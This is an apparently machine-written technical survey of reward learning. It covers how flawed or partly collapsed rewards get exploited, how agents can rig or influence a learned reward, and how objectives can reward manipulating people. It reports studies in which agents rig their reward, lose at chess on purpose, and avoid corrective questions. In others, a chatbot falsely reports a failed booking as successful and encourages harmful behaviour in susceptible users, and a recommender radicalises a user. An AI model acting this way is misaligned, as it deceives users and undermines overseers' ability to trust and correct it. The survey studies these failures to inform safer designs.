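The relabeller is a fixed formula that rescales the achieved rewards to add up to one. Because it isn't trained, the study is evidence of how narrow labels affect a policy, but it doesn't show that a learned relabeller's labels would become narrow. The labels narrow here because the robot's own behaviour covers so few trade-offs.

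Bonin and colleagues tested four algorithms on nine tasks, scoring each policy by its average result over many weightings. Relabelling worsened results in 19 of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task, improved them in one and had no clear effect in 16. The largest drop was four standard deviations. In the 19 combinations that got worse, the policy's value was more than a tenth below the baseline's on an average of 69% of weightings.

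These results use a corrected formula. The usual version sets negative rewards to zero before rescaling, and energy costs are always negative, so its labels could never favor saving energy. On the four tasks with an energy cost, between 86% and 100% of the labels put all the weight on one objective or spread it evenly, whatever the robot had done. For one algorithm on a two-objective walking task, the usual formula led to a loss of 1.41 standard deviations and the corrected one to no measurable change, so the missing objective had accounted for all of the apparent harm there.

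The study also contains the best evidence against the claim that partial collapse is generally as bad as total collapse. Using only one algorithm, on the two-objective hopping task, Bonin and colleagues relabelled each step of experience with a fixed probability. Performance held up when they relabelled a quarter or half of the steps, fell by half a standard deviation at three quarters, and fell by 3.5 standard deviations when they relabelled every step. A minority of original weightings was therefore enough to keep the policy usable. A related repair, which mixed three parts original weights with one part achieved weights, worked much more widely. It brought 16 of the 19 harmed combinations back to baseline and reduced the share of weightings with a substantial loss from 69% to 6%.

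That reassurance may not apply to the grid world. In the robot tasks, every step earns some reward under every weighting, so the policy can still learn something from each original label. An agent that has never followed "pick up the blue ball" correctly gets only zeros for that instruction, and keeping those attempts in memory does not show it how to succeed.

Bonin and colleagues computed an effective number of trade-offs, which falls when one trade-off serves most weightings, and found that it was only weakly related to the harm. In the worst case for one algorithm, the policy kept a varied set of trade-offs but did badly on every weighting. In the one combination that improved, the policy concentrated on a few trade-offs that happened to be good. The share of weightings with a substantial loss tracked the harm much more closely, but both are calculated from the same final results, so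 that share isn't an independent explanation of the harm.

Training error did not reveal the harm either, because the harm came from the networks learning the narrow set of labels well. In 34 of the 36 combinations, the network that estimates future reward had smaller errors on relabelled experience than on the original. Discarding relabelled steps with large errors recovered only 62% of the loss on two tasks where mixing recovered most or all of it.

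### Failures that score as well as successes

A reward loses discrimination when it gives some failures the same score as a success, or a higher one. Take a language model that gives a worthless answer 1% of the time and good answers the other 99%. The learned reward gives the worthless answer 1.0 and the good ones 0.8. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, or base policy, $\pi_0$:

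$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and $\beta$ sets how much it costs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative for each answer to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to one. This gives $\log\pi(y)=\log\pi_0(y)+R(y)/\beta$ plus a constant, and therefore

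$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The odds of a worthless answer start at 1 to 99, and training multiplies them by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ the multiplier is about 7.4, and worthless answers make up 7% of the output. With $\beta=0.02$ the multiplier is about 22,000, and worthless answers make up 99.6%. The share jumps because the KL penalty for giving only the worthless answer falls below the 0.2 that the score can gain. A policy that does this has a KL divergence of $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, from the starting policy, so the penalty is 0.46 at $\beta=0.1$ but only 0.09 at $\beta=0.02$.

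Under strong optimisation, the size of the flawed region hardly matters, so one blind spot is about as bad as two. If the base policy gives worthless answers 2% of the time instead of 1%, their final share rises from 7% to 13% with $\beta=0.1$, but only from 99.6% to 99.8% with the stronger optimisation of $\beta=0.02$.

Partial collapse can be much worse than total collapse. If the reward gives every answer the same score, the exponential factor cancels and the best policy is the base policy, which still gives good answers 99% of the time. But a reward that is wrong about one answer in a hundred can make the model give that answer almost every time. The difference is smaller when the base policy is poor, because an agent that nearly always fails will keep failing under a constant reward, and a misleading reward has less room to make it worse.

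Wrong answers in the reward's flawed region can dominate without outscoring correct ones if the policy finds them more easily. Suppose 0.1% of the base policy's answers are correct and score 1, 5% are wrong but also score 1, and the rest are wrong and score 0. With $\beta=0.1$, training nearly eliminates the answers that score 0 and keeps the original ratio of 50 wrong answers that score 1 to each correct answer. The average score ends up above 0.99, but only about 2% of answers are correct.

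### Good on average, wrong where it counts

A reward with one bad region can look excellent on ordinary behaviour. Extend the first example so that the base policy also gives plainly bad answers 10% of the time, which the reward correctly scores at 0. Good answers now make up 89% and worthless high-scoring ones 1%. If a good answer is truly worth 1 and any other answer 0, the correlation between score and true value is 0.92. Yet the result of training depends entirely on how hard it pushes:

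| Policy | Good answers | High-scoring worthless answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 89% | 1% | 0.72 |
| Trained with $\beta=0.1$ | 92% | 8% | 0.82 |
| Trained with $\beta=0.02$ | 0.4% | 99.6% | 1.00 |

Mild optimisation helps, because removing the plainly bad answers is worth more than the extra worthless ones cost. Strong optimisation then destroys nearly everything.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that separates the two outcomes. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ on the base policy's behaviour, and let the two $\sigma$s be their standard deviations there. For any policy $\pi$ that does nothing the base policy never does,

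$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\chi^2$ is another measure of how far the policy has moved. In the example with $\beta=0.1$, the bound guarantees an improvement of 0.10 standard deviations in the true reward, and the actual improvement is 0.11. With $\beta=0.02$ it allows a fall of 3.0, and the actual fall is 2.8. A designer can't compute these figures without knowing $r$, which requires some access to the true reward.

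The bound uses $\chi^2$ because this measure is much more sensitive than KL divergence to rare behaviour. If a policy always gives an answer that the base policy gives once in a million tries, the KL divergence is about 14 and $\chi^2$ is about a million. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward, where enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. For example, if the one-in-a-million answer has a mistaken score of 1,000, giving it 1% of the time raises the average score by 10 with a KL divergence of only 0.08.

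A single flawed region did this kind of damage in a small grid world used by Laidlaw and colleagues. A robot is supposed to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, which earned a true reward of 5.86. Training on the proxy without any penalty lowered the true reward to 2.35, while training on the true reward raised it to 8.54.

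*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such a fall occurs by varying the strength of optimisation in small simulated environments, using proxies that ranged from close to the true reward to nearly unrelated to it. The true reward rose and then fell as optimisation grew stronger in 19.3% of the experiments, so optimising an imperfect proxy strongly often does not cause this fall. The percentage depends on how the study generated its rewards, and is a poor guide to the rate for learned rewards in practice.

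Their explanation uses the space of visit counts that Skalse and colleagues used to define hacking. The possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces, and training moves the policy through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the shape, this also raises the true reward, as long as the directions that raise the two rewards fastest are less than 90 degrees apart. Once the policy reaches a face, it can only slide along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Each further face it meets is another chance for this to happen. The risk therefore grows as optimisation gets stronger and as the angle between the two rewards widens.

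### Scattered errors and concentrated ones

The overall error rate of a reward says surprisingly little about which outcome to expect. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training with a checker that sometimes passes wrong answers and fails right ones. The model writes several answers to each question, and each answer gets credit according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer, it changes at the rate

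$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\eta J\,[p(1-p)]^2}{\sigma(p)}$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training steps, $\sigma(p)$ is the spread of the rewards, and $J$, which is unrelated to the value of a policy, is the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. Everything except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether wrong answers become more or less common. When $J$ is above zero, wrong answers die out, and noise in the checker only slows this. When $J$ is zero, the checker is uninformative, and the model drifts without getting systematically better or worse. When $J$ is below zero, wrong answers take over.

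Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter language model to write Python programs while corrupting its rewards at different rates. As predicted, its accuracy rose when right answers were more likely than wrong ones to be rewarded, and fell when they were less likely. By this account, a model can still learn from a checker that passes 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones.

A high $J$ at the start of training is reassuring only if the checker's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. $J$ is the share of right answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of wrong answer, and the checker always rejects nine of them and always passes the tenth. It also passes 90% of right answers. $J$ then starts at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, well above the noisy checker's 0.3. But the tenth kind passes more often than right answers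 do, so it becomes more common relative to them throughout training. As the other nine kinds disappear, the share of wrong answers that pass climbs towards 100%, and $J$ falls towards −0.1. Rad and colleagues note that both pass rates can drift during training, and that their equation gives only the direction of change at each moment.

### When an encoder loses some of its dimensions

Partial collapse also occurs in image encoders trained without human labels. In contrastive learning, the encoder learns to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same image and different embeddings to different images. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) reports that this method prevents complete collapse, in which all embeddings shrink to one point, but that the embeddings still fall into a subspace with fewer dimensions than are available. The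 paper calls this *dimensional collapse* and attributes it to strong alteration of the images along the affected features and to a tendency of training itself to favour solutions with fewer dimensions.

Dimensional collapse seems to harm later tasks gradually. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes measures of this collapse as a good proxy for how well the embeddings serve those tasks. It also shows that collapse can be confined to one part of a network. Many methods add a final block, called a projector, that is used only during training. In the paper's illustration, the embeddings collapse after the projector but not before it.

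Losing a single dimension can be much more serious when a reward depends on distances between embeddings than it is for a classifier, which loses only a modest amount of detail. If the encoder cannot tell a tipped cup from an upright one, a planner that should keep the cup upright scores just as well when it tips it over. The encoder may still be perfectly accurate in its other dimensions, and counting those would not show that the one for tilt is missing.

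The two causes suggest where to look for such losses. For example, Denamganaï and colleagues vary the colours of the images in the communication game that trains their relabeller and predicate, although the instructions name colours. They did not test whether this removes colour information, and their agents' messages in fact mentioned visible colours more often than visible shapes. But choices like this could make a predicate accept a red ball when the instruction asks for a blue one.

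### What equal harm requires

None of these papers states when a partly collapsed reward does as much harm as an uninformative one. The examples suggest four conditions under which a reward stops discriminating, but these are inferred from the arithmetic and are not an established result.

The policy must be able to reach the flawed region for this harm to occur. Under the KL formula, an answer with zero probability in the base policy keeps zero probability, however high its score. Rad and colleagues find the same limit in their model. This limit offers less protection in a grid world or a robot task, because agents that explore can discover behaviour they did not start with.

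The region must score at least as high as honest success. If the worthless answer in the first example scored 0.7 instead of 1.0, training would reduce its share from 1% to 0.4% with $\beta=0.1$ and to less than 0.01% with $\beta=0.02$. An equal score is enough only when the region is easier to reach than success.

Optimisation must be strong enough to find the worthless answers. In the first example, they outnumber good ones once $\beta$ falls below $0.2/\ln 99$, or about 0.044. If the base policy gave the worthless answer once in a million tries, the threshold would be about 0.014. Rarer worthless answers take stronger optimisation to find, but the required strength, $1/\beta$, grows only logarithmically with their rarity.

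The final condition is that no independent signal corrects the error later. Suppose the designers check a random fraction $q$ of the answers during training, and replace the learned score with 1 for a good answer and 0 for a worthless one. A worthless answer then scores $1-q$ on average, and a good one scores $0.8+0.2q$. The good answer has the higher average when $q$ exceeds one sixth.

Partial loss of coverage does as much harm as total collapse only under different conditions. The untaught goals must matter to whoever uses the agent, and the agent must not learn them through generalisation or from the environment's own reward. The goals that are taught must also be a negligible part of the task. The three-instruction relabeller does not clearly meet these conditions when the task has 18 instructions, but it would come close if the task had 1,800.

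The timing of the independent checks matters as much as their number. The correction at one sixth works because the checks are made on answers the policy is currently giving. If 100 of the base policy's answers were checked before training instead, they would include one worthless answer on average, with a 37% chance of including none. In that case, the reward would be fitted without any evidence against the answer that training goes on to favour.

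## Learning a reward from experience that the agent controls

Checking a policy's current behavior also gives the policy some influence over the evidence that shapes its reward. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out what an agent would do if it fully exploited this influence. Their agent learns its reward and acts on it within a single run. It knows how its actions can change what it learns and picks the policy with the highest expected reward.

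A run is a fixed number of alternating actions and observations, and the full sequence is a *history* $h$. A reward function $R$ assigns a number to each complete history. A *reward-learning process* $\rho$ is any rule that takes a history and returns a probability for each reward function, written $P(R\mid h,\rho)$. This definition is broad enough to cover both an agent that asks a programmer what to do and an agent that writes down a goal for itself and then adopts it.

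The agent may not know which environment $\mu$ it is in, so it starts with a prior $\xi$, which gives each possible environment a probability. The value of a policy is then

$$V(\pi)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R(h)$$

The history affects the inner sum through both the reward that each reward function assigns to it, $R(h)$, and the probability that the agent ends up with that function, $P(R\mid h,\rho)$. The agent can therefore gain by doing better under a given reward function or by steering towards one that assigns more reward, and both gains count equally in the formula.

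### A child asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue. The banker reward function $R_B$ gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function $R_D$ gives 1, because banking is the easier goal. The child asks either the mother or the father and adopts the reward function for the career that parent names. This procedure can be riggable, unriggable but influenceable, or uninfluenceable, depending on what the parents might say.

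Suppose first that the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows this. The child can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask, and it asks the mother because it can then earn a reward of 10 instead of 1. This process is *riggable* because the expected reward function (the probability-weighted average of the possible ones) depends on the policy. In an *unriggable* process, the expected reward function is the same for every policy, from any point in the run onwards.

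*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that accompanies the paper, explains the condition with a coin. If you look at a tossed coin, you become certain how it landed, but your belief in heads, averaged over what you might see, stays at 50%. If you turn the coin to heads yourself, you also become certain, but the average moves to 100%.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, the expected reward function is $(R_B+R_D)/2$, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because the parents disagree half the time, and then the child's choice of parent determines the career.

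If the parents always agree, the child can only discover the answer. The process is then *uninfluenceable*, which means that some rule $\eta$ assigns reward functions to environments, and the agent's beliefs about its reward follow from its beliefs about its environment:

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

No such rule exists when the parents answer independently. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of $R_B$, so $\eta$ would have to assign $R_B$ to that world. A child who asks the father becomes certain of $R_D$, so $\eta$ would also have to assign $R_D$ to the same world.

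Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An agent's actions can reveal which environment it is in but can't change which one it is in, so its beliefs about the environment average out to the prior whatever it does. The expected reward function is an average over those beliefs, so it doesn't depend on the policy either.

### Losing at chess on purpose

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions for white and black without swapping the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent gets its reward when its opponent wins, and losing deliberately is much easier than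 winning. If it would normally win three games in ten, swapping raises its expected reward from 0.3 to nearly 1.

Unriggability fixes how often each reward function comes up on average, but the agent can still choose the circumstances in which it comes up.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, as the set of all deterministic environments always is, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after each history. Both processes lead to the same optimal behaviour because value depends only on these expected reward functions.

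This does not make the chess agent safe. The matching process exists only if we allow strange environments and strange reward functions. The chess example needs worlds in which the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the rewards alone and tails if it swaps them. *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that the theorem may require "impossible" environments. For the parents who answer independently, the matching rule assigns the reward $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$ to the world where both say "banker", and an equal mixture of $R_B$ and $R_D$ to each world where they disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother can't tell which of two worlds it is in, and the average of their rewards is exactly $R_B$. But the reward for the world where both say "banker" penalizes success as a doctor, which nobody would have intended.

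Neither condition ensures that the agent learns the right thing. In the post's other example, an AI wants to know whether people prefer cake or death, and it can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. If it immediately asks a guard at random and adopts the answer, it is learning a fact about the world, though the answer is wrong half the time. Working out which guard is honest and then asking that one is riggable, although it seems like a better plan. If the AI expects the honest guard to say "cake" and finds death easier to provide, it can stop investigating just before it becomes certain, or force the guard to change the answer.

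### Giving up reward with certainty

A riggable learning process can make an agent do worse according to every reward function it might learn. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever reward function the child ends up with, and that the child knows the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor".

| | Pay under the banker reward | Pay under the doctor reward | Reward the child adopts |
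|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor |

Asking the father gives 1 more reward in both columns. But the agent compares the 9 it would get as a banker with the 1 it would get as a doctor, so it asks the mother. It would ask her as long as doing so reduced its reward by less than 9.

Armstrong and colleagues define a policy as *sacrificing reward with certainty* if some other policy is guaranteed to do better under every reward function the process could produce. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. If policy A is guaranteed to beat policy B under every reward function, then each reward function has a threshold that A always exceeds and B never reaches. The average of these thresholds, weighted by the probability of each reward function, is the same for both policies because the process is unriggable. A's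 value is above that average and B's is below it, so B can't be the best policy. In the child's case, the thresholds could be 9.5 for the banker reward and 0.5 for the doctor reward. The proof fails there because asking the mother raises the average threshold from 0.5 to 9.5.

In the other direction, Armstrong and colleagues show that for every riggable process, one can change the values that the reward functions assign, without changing the learning rule, so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. The original reward functions need not lead to such a sacrifice. Without the fee, for example, the child's process is just as riggable, but asking the mother sacrifices nothing.

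The construction starts at a point where two actions lead to different expected reward functions. Every reward function gives 1 less after the first action than after the second. The reward function expected from the first action gives 1 after the first action and 2 after the second, while the one expected from the second action gives −1 after the first action and 0 after the second. The agent takes the first action and gets 1, since the second would give it 0. Whether a riggable process causes this kind of loss in practice therefore depends on the rewards.

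### What trained agents did

The researchers also trained agents on a four-by-three grid. Money, worth 10 under the banker reward function, is one step north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward function, is one step south. The father is one step west and the mother is two steps east. The agent loses 0.1 for every step. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward is the average of the two functions. After that, its reward is the function named by the first parent it asked.

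They compared this standard agent with a counterfactual one, whose reward is whatever the mother would say if asked. They treated the mother's answer as the true reward in every comparison.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent learns to do | Its own score | Its true score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
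| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent makes a pointless trip to ask the mother. Her answer is certain in advance, but the agent's reward changes only when it hears the answer. Money taken without asking would count for half, giving a score of 4.9. The round trip takes five steps instead of one but raises the score to 9.5.

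When both parents would say "doctor", the agent scores 0.7 if it asks the nearer one. If it never asks, it keeps its mixed reward and scores 4.9 for money that is actually worth nothing. This is a clear case of reward hacking because the agent learned to avoid an available question that would have corrected its reward.

The third case is unriggable, but the agent still does badly. It asks the father because he is closer. The parents disagree half the time, and then the agent collects the wrong object and its true reward is −0.3. Its true reward averages 2.45, less than the 4.9 it would have averaged by the mother's standard if it had taken the money without asking anyone.

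The counterfactual agent has a higher true score partly because the comparison uses the rule that this agent optimises. The way the standard agent failed is more informative, and it matched the theory closely.

### Asking what would have been said

The counterfactual agent uses a general fix, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An agent told to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence that reward. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the message itself. The fix is to refer to what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but that message gives it no information about the reward it is supposed to maximise.

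To apply this to any reward-learning process:

1. Choose a default policy, which need not be a good one.
2. For each possible environment, work out which histories the default policy would produce there.
3. Run the original learning process on those histories, and assign the resulting reward functions to that environment.

The agent's real policy plays no part in these steps, so the result is uninfluenceable by construction.

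The remedy moves much of the difficulty to the design stage. The designer has to choose the default policy, and that choice can determine which answer counts as correct. In the grid, the default was to walk east to the mother. If it had been to walk west, the father's answer would have been the correct one, and the standard agent would have earned a true 5.2 in the third case. The agent must also be able to work out what would have happened under the default policy. Everitt and colleagues say it can learn to estimate this if stable mechanisms produce the reward and work the same way in the real and imagined worlds, though the calculation can require a lot of computing. A rule such as "what a parent would say if asked" also needs definitions of "parent" and "ask" that apply to the agent's actual observations.

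Later corrections also cause problems. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues note that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy. For example, a default policy that never played the Pong agent's endless volleys would not have prompted the judgements needed to correct that agent.

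Armstrong and colleagues also describe an algebraic fix that adds a correction to the reward functions after each action so that their average stays constant. This removes riggability but not the kind of manipulation in the chess example. It can also produce mixtures with negative weights, such as $\tfrac32R-\tfrac12R'$, which reward the agent for doing badly at one of the original goals.

### Incentives in a causal diagram

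Everitt and colleagues study the same danger, which they call *feedback tampering*, with causal influence diagrams. Arrows in such a diagram run from each quantity to whatever it directly affects. An agent can have a reason to change a quantity to get more reward only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that quantity, to a reward. If users keep updating the reward function, such a chain runs from the agent's present action through its next reward function to its next reward.

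This method needs no probabilities, but it can only rule incentives out. A chain of arrows means that an incentive is possible, but it may not exist. For the child's question, the obvious diagram is the same in all three versions, with an arrow from the choice of parent to the answer and another from the answer to the reward function. We need the probabilities to see that parents who always agree are safe to ask.

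One solution in their account is *direct learning*. The agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which its actions can't change, and treats what users tell it as evidence about that function. Feedback then affects reward only by informing the agent's later actions. Under certain assumptions, including that feedback doesn't directly affect the rest of the world, the agent's only reason to influence feedback is to make it more informative. In the grid world of rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as it can.

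An agent that seeks information can also cause problems. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Direct learning also requires designers to supply a model of how feedback relates to what the user wants, because the agent never observes the intended reward. A common model assumes that users pursue their goals more or less rationally. This describes honest feedback reasonably well but fails for feedback that the agent has corrupted.

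For the problem of later corrections, they suggest a compromise in which the agent learns its reward by an uninfluenceable process but plans as though that process will never change. The agent then has no reason to resist if users replace the process, for instance with one that simply outputs the current reward function.

A learning process can be unriggable and still produce a bad reward. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines an agent whose reward, fixed with certainty from the start, is how much its teacher smiles. The learning process is unriggable because nothing can change its result, but the agent still has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. Armstrong and colleagues grant that their conditions apply to the learning process and not to the resulting reward. The objection still matters because in most applications the person who supplies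 the reward is part of the environment the agent acts on.

### When the person changes

A reward-learning process can be uninfluenceable only if there is a fixed fact for the agent to discover. If the agent can change what a person wants, there may be no such fact. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such changes by giving the person a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the agent's actions can change the person's state.

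In one of their examples, an AI recommender can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob objects to the first exposure and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure +100. A recommender that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each moment gains by showing him the theories if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than it would get by leaving him alone.

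Judging everything by Bob's original preferences fixes this case but causes problems in others. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep him believing in conspiracies and steer him back if he starts to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly argues that systems closely aligned with users' past preferences become more misaligned as the society around them changes.

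The closest equivalent to the counterfactual remedy is to judge each step by the preferences the person would have had without the AI. The system then can't gain by changing the person's preferences, but it may still change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but will not become one unless an assistant pushes him, and he would hate the life once he had it. Without the AI he would go on longing to be a poet, so this objective favours making him one, even though he would then rate his life at −10 per step.

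Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious one allows only policies that every version of the person would consider at least as good as having no AI. In Bob's case, that leaves only doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can describe an influence that people would welcome, so the mathematics alone can't determine which preferences should count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats some influence on preferences as unavoidable and examines which forms are acceptable.

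This limits what uninfluenceability can achieve. In the grid, the researchers declared that the mother was right. For Bob or Derek, someone has to make that decision on moral grounds before applying the counterfactual method.

### How much of this needs a planner

In the theory, the agent knows how its reward-learning process works and plans accordingly. Most training does not give agents that knowledge, but the results may still apply to existing systems.

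The grid agents complicate that conclusion because Armstrong and colleagues trained them by Q-learning, which works by trial and error and does not require a model of how the reward is learned. The agent's state included its current belief about its reward, so the algorithm could learn that the same square of money was worth more after a visit to the mother. The reward also changed during an episode, and the agent could try again over many episodes. The agent could therefore learn to rig its reward without foresight, as long as the reward changed within the period over which training credits an action with later rewards.

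*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) adds a small piece of evidence. One of its rewards goes to an agent the first time it picks up, drops or toggles something in each episode. When the agents also had a free action that reset the reward, they collected nearly the highest total possible in an episode, and their learning collapsed.

Standard training on human preferences usually doesn't meet this condition, because each policy update treats the reward model as fixed. The theorems about rigging therefore don't apply directly. Everitt and colleagues also model agents that learn while deployed. They expect many of their results to hold in some form when data collection and learning are separate, but leave the details to later work.

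A chatbot can also learn to manipulate the user within a single conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, because users gave bad ratings when it admitted the failure. In another setting, the user was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation higher, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.

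In a setting modelled on therapy, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of users susceptible. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and behaved properly with the rest. Language models played all the users, and the background text for susceptible ones included hints that they were gullible or dependent, which the chatbot could use as a cue. The researchers also concede that the smoking scenario is unrealistic. None of this is strictly rigging, because the rule that turned a user's reaction into a rating stayed the same throughout. But it shows that a chatbot can learn through ordinary training to influence the source of its feedback without being told how that feedback works.

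Shortening the period over which an action earns credit removes some of these incentives. A system that optimizes only one or two steps ahead has no incentive to convert Bob. *MONA* (2025) uses causal diagrams to prove that ordinary reinforcement learning can create an incentive to control every later state and reward, while training on immediate reward and an overseer's approval creates none beyond the current step. A short horizon would not prevent a false claim about a booking, though, because the claim earns its good rating immediately. Carroll and colleagues add that short-horizon recommenders in particular have an incentive to show clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later.

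Some proposals for future systems would bring training closer to what Armstrong and colleagues assume. The critical essay *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a plan that would use feedback from users to adjust an agent's reward function while the agent learns. If training also credited the agent's actions over a period long enough to include those adjustments, the agent could learn to choose whom to ask, or to avoid asking, as the grid agents did.

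## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Designers can train a language model without feedback from anyone by computing the reward from the model's own answers. In mathematics, training normally rewards answers that match a known solution. When no solution is available, the model's most common answer can take its place. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls its version test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions, without the solutions.

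Suppose a model answers a question eight times, giving 12 four times, 7 twice, and 5 and 9 once each. The most common answer, 12, becomes the *pseudo-label*, which stands in for the true answer. If $a(y_i)$ is the final answer in sample $y_i$ and $\hat a$ is the pseudo-label, the reward is

$$r(y_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a(y_i)=\hat a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The average reward here is 0.5. A sample's *advantage* is its reward minus this average, so it is 0.5 for each sample that answered 12 and −0.5 for the rest. Training makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The updated model's new answers then determine the next pseudo-label. Zuo and colleagues drew 64 answers per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them. Despite the name *majority-vote reward*, the winning answer needs only more votes than any other answer, not more than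 half.

Agreement is one of several rewards that need only the model's own output. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, group it with rewards for certainty, such as low entropy and high self-certainty. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, measures how widely a set of probabilities spreads and is zero when one outcome is certain. Self-certainty is high when the model's probabilities for the next word are far from equal. All of these rewards tend to rise as the model becomes surer of its output, whether or not the output is right.

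### Why agreement feeds itself

The dynamics are easiest to follow with a slightly gentler reward. Let the model give answer $i$ with probability $p_i$, and let the reward for that answer also be $p_i$. This is the average result of using one randomly chosen sample as the pseudo-label, which Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, call a random vote. The average reward is then $\sum_j p_j^2$, and the advantage of answer $i$ is

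$$A_i=p_i-\sum_j p_j^2$$

Take three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The squares add up to 0.38, so the advantages are 0.12, −0.08 and −0.18. A natural-gradient step is a gradient step that measures distance by how much the probabilities change, rather than the parameters. If the model can set the three probabilities freely, a step of size $\eta$ gives

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i\,e^{\eta A_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\eta A_j}}$$

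With $\eta=1$, the leading answer rises from 0.50 to about 0.56. Repeating the step gives:

| Steps taken | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The calculation never uses the correct answer. If B is correct, five steps cut the model's accuracy on this question from 30% to 6%.

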